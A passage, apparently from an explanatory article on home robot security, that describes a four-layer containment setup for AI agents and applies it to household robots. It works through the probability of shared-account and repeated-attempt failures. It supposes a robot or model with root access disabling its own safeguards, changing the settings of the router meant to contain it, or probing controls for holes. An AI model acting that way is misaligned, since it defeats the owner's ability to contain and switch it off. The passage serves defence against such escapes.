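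They ran the agent in virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one, and put the barriers outside them. There were four layers:

- A traffic filter blocked everything leaving the virtual machines unless a rule permitted it.
- A proxy, or go-between, made it look as if the internet was available for downloads, but supplied only files that the researchers had saved in advance.
- The real servers had their own blocks, which closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory, including any through the proxy.
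- An attestation service kept the agent from starting by accident outside the test environment.

Another program checked the rules continuously, and a separate one restored any that had been disturbed. The first three layers limit an agent that is already running, while the attestation service mainly guards against researchers' mistakes, such as starting the agent on the wrong machine.

A program with root access can change many of a robot's usual safeguards, including a setting that turns off Bluetooth, a firewall on the robot and a list of forbidden actions in the model's instructions. Removing the radio module still works against such a program, as do ownership rules at the maker's broker and a separate motion controller that limits force, provided that the main computer can't reprogram the controller.

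A home router works as a barrier only under certain conditions. Any device on the home network can normally open the router's settings page, and the owner has often never changed the password. A robot on the main network might therefore be able to change the settings of the router meant to contain it. The owner should set a strong password, keep it where the robot's cameras can't see it, and put the robot on a network segment from which it can't open the settings page.

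The proxy is perhaps the easiest layer to adapt. A robot could fetch maps, voices or updates from a small hub in the home that holds only files the owner has approved, so it would not need any route to the internet to get them.

### When three controls depend on one account

Guan and colleagues call their four layers independent, which matters for the same reason as it does with signing keys. Suppose a household relies on three controls: a router that blocks the robot's internet access, a hub that approves its updates and a remote switch that cuts power to its motors. Each has a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

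0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%.

Now suppose the owner manages all three controls through one cloud account, and the 10% is the chance of someone getting into that account. An intruder who logs in can open the router, approve an update and disable the switch, so the chance that all three fail is 10%, the same as for one control.

Most homes would fall somewhere between these cases. Let *c* be the chance that the shared account fails, and *q* the chance that a control fails for some other reason while the account is sound. To keep each control's total failure rate at 10%, *q* has to be (0.1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), and the chance that all three fail is

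*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³.

| Chance that the shared account fails | Chance that each control fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared failure makes the household about eleven times as likely to lose all its protection. The middle column is the same in every row, so testing the controls one at a time would reveal no difference between the safest arrangement and the worst.

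Controls can share more than an account. The router and the hub might run the same version of Linux, or the robot's maker might supply both the hub and the switch. Passwords leaked from other websites may have been enough to let strangers into the Ecovacs vacuums, and the same method would work on an account that controls a barrier.

The calculation also treats failure as a matter of chance, which suits a power cut better than a persistent intruder. If every attempt had its own separate 0.1% chance of getting past all three controls, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

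1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the 10% instead means that one control in ten has a permanent hole, repeated attempts don't add to the risk in this way, but a model that keeps trying is more likely to find any holes that exist. In both cases, a control that reports failed attempts to a person, who can then switch the robot off, is more useful to the owner than one that blocks them silently.
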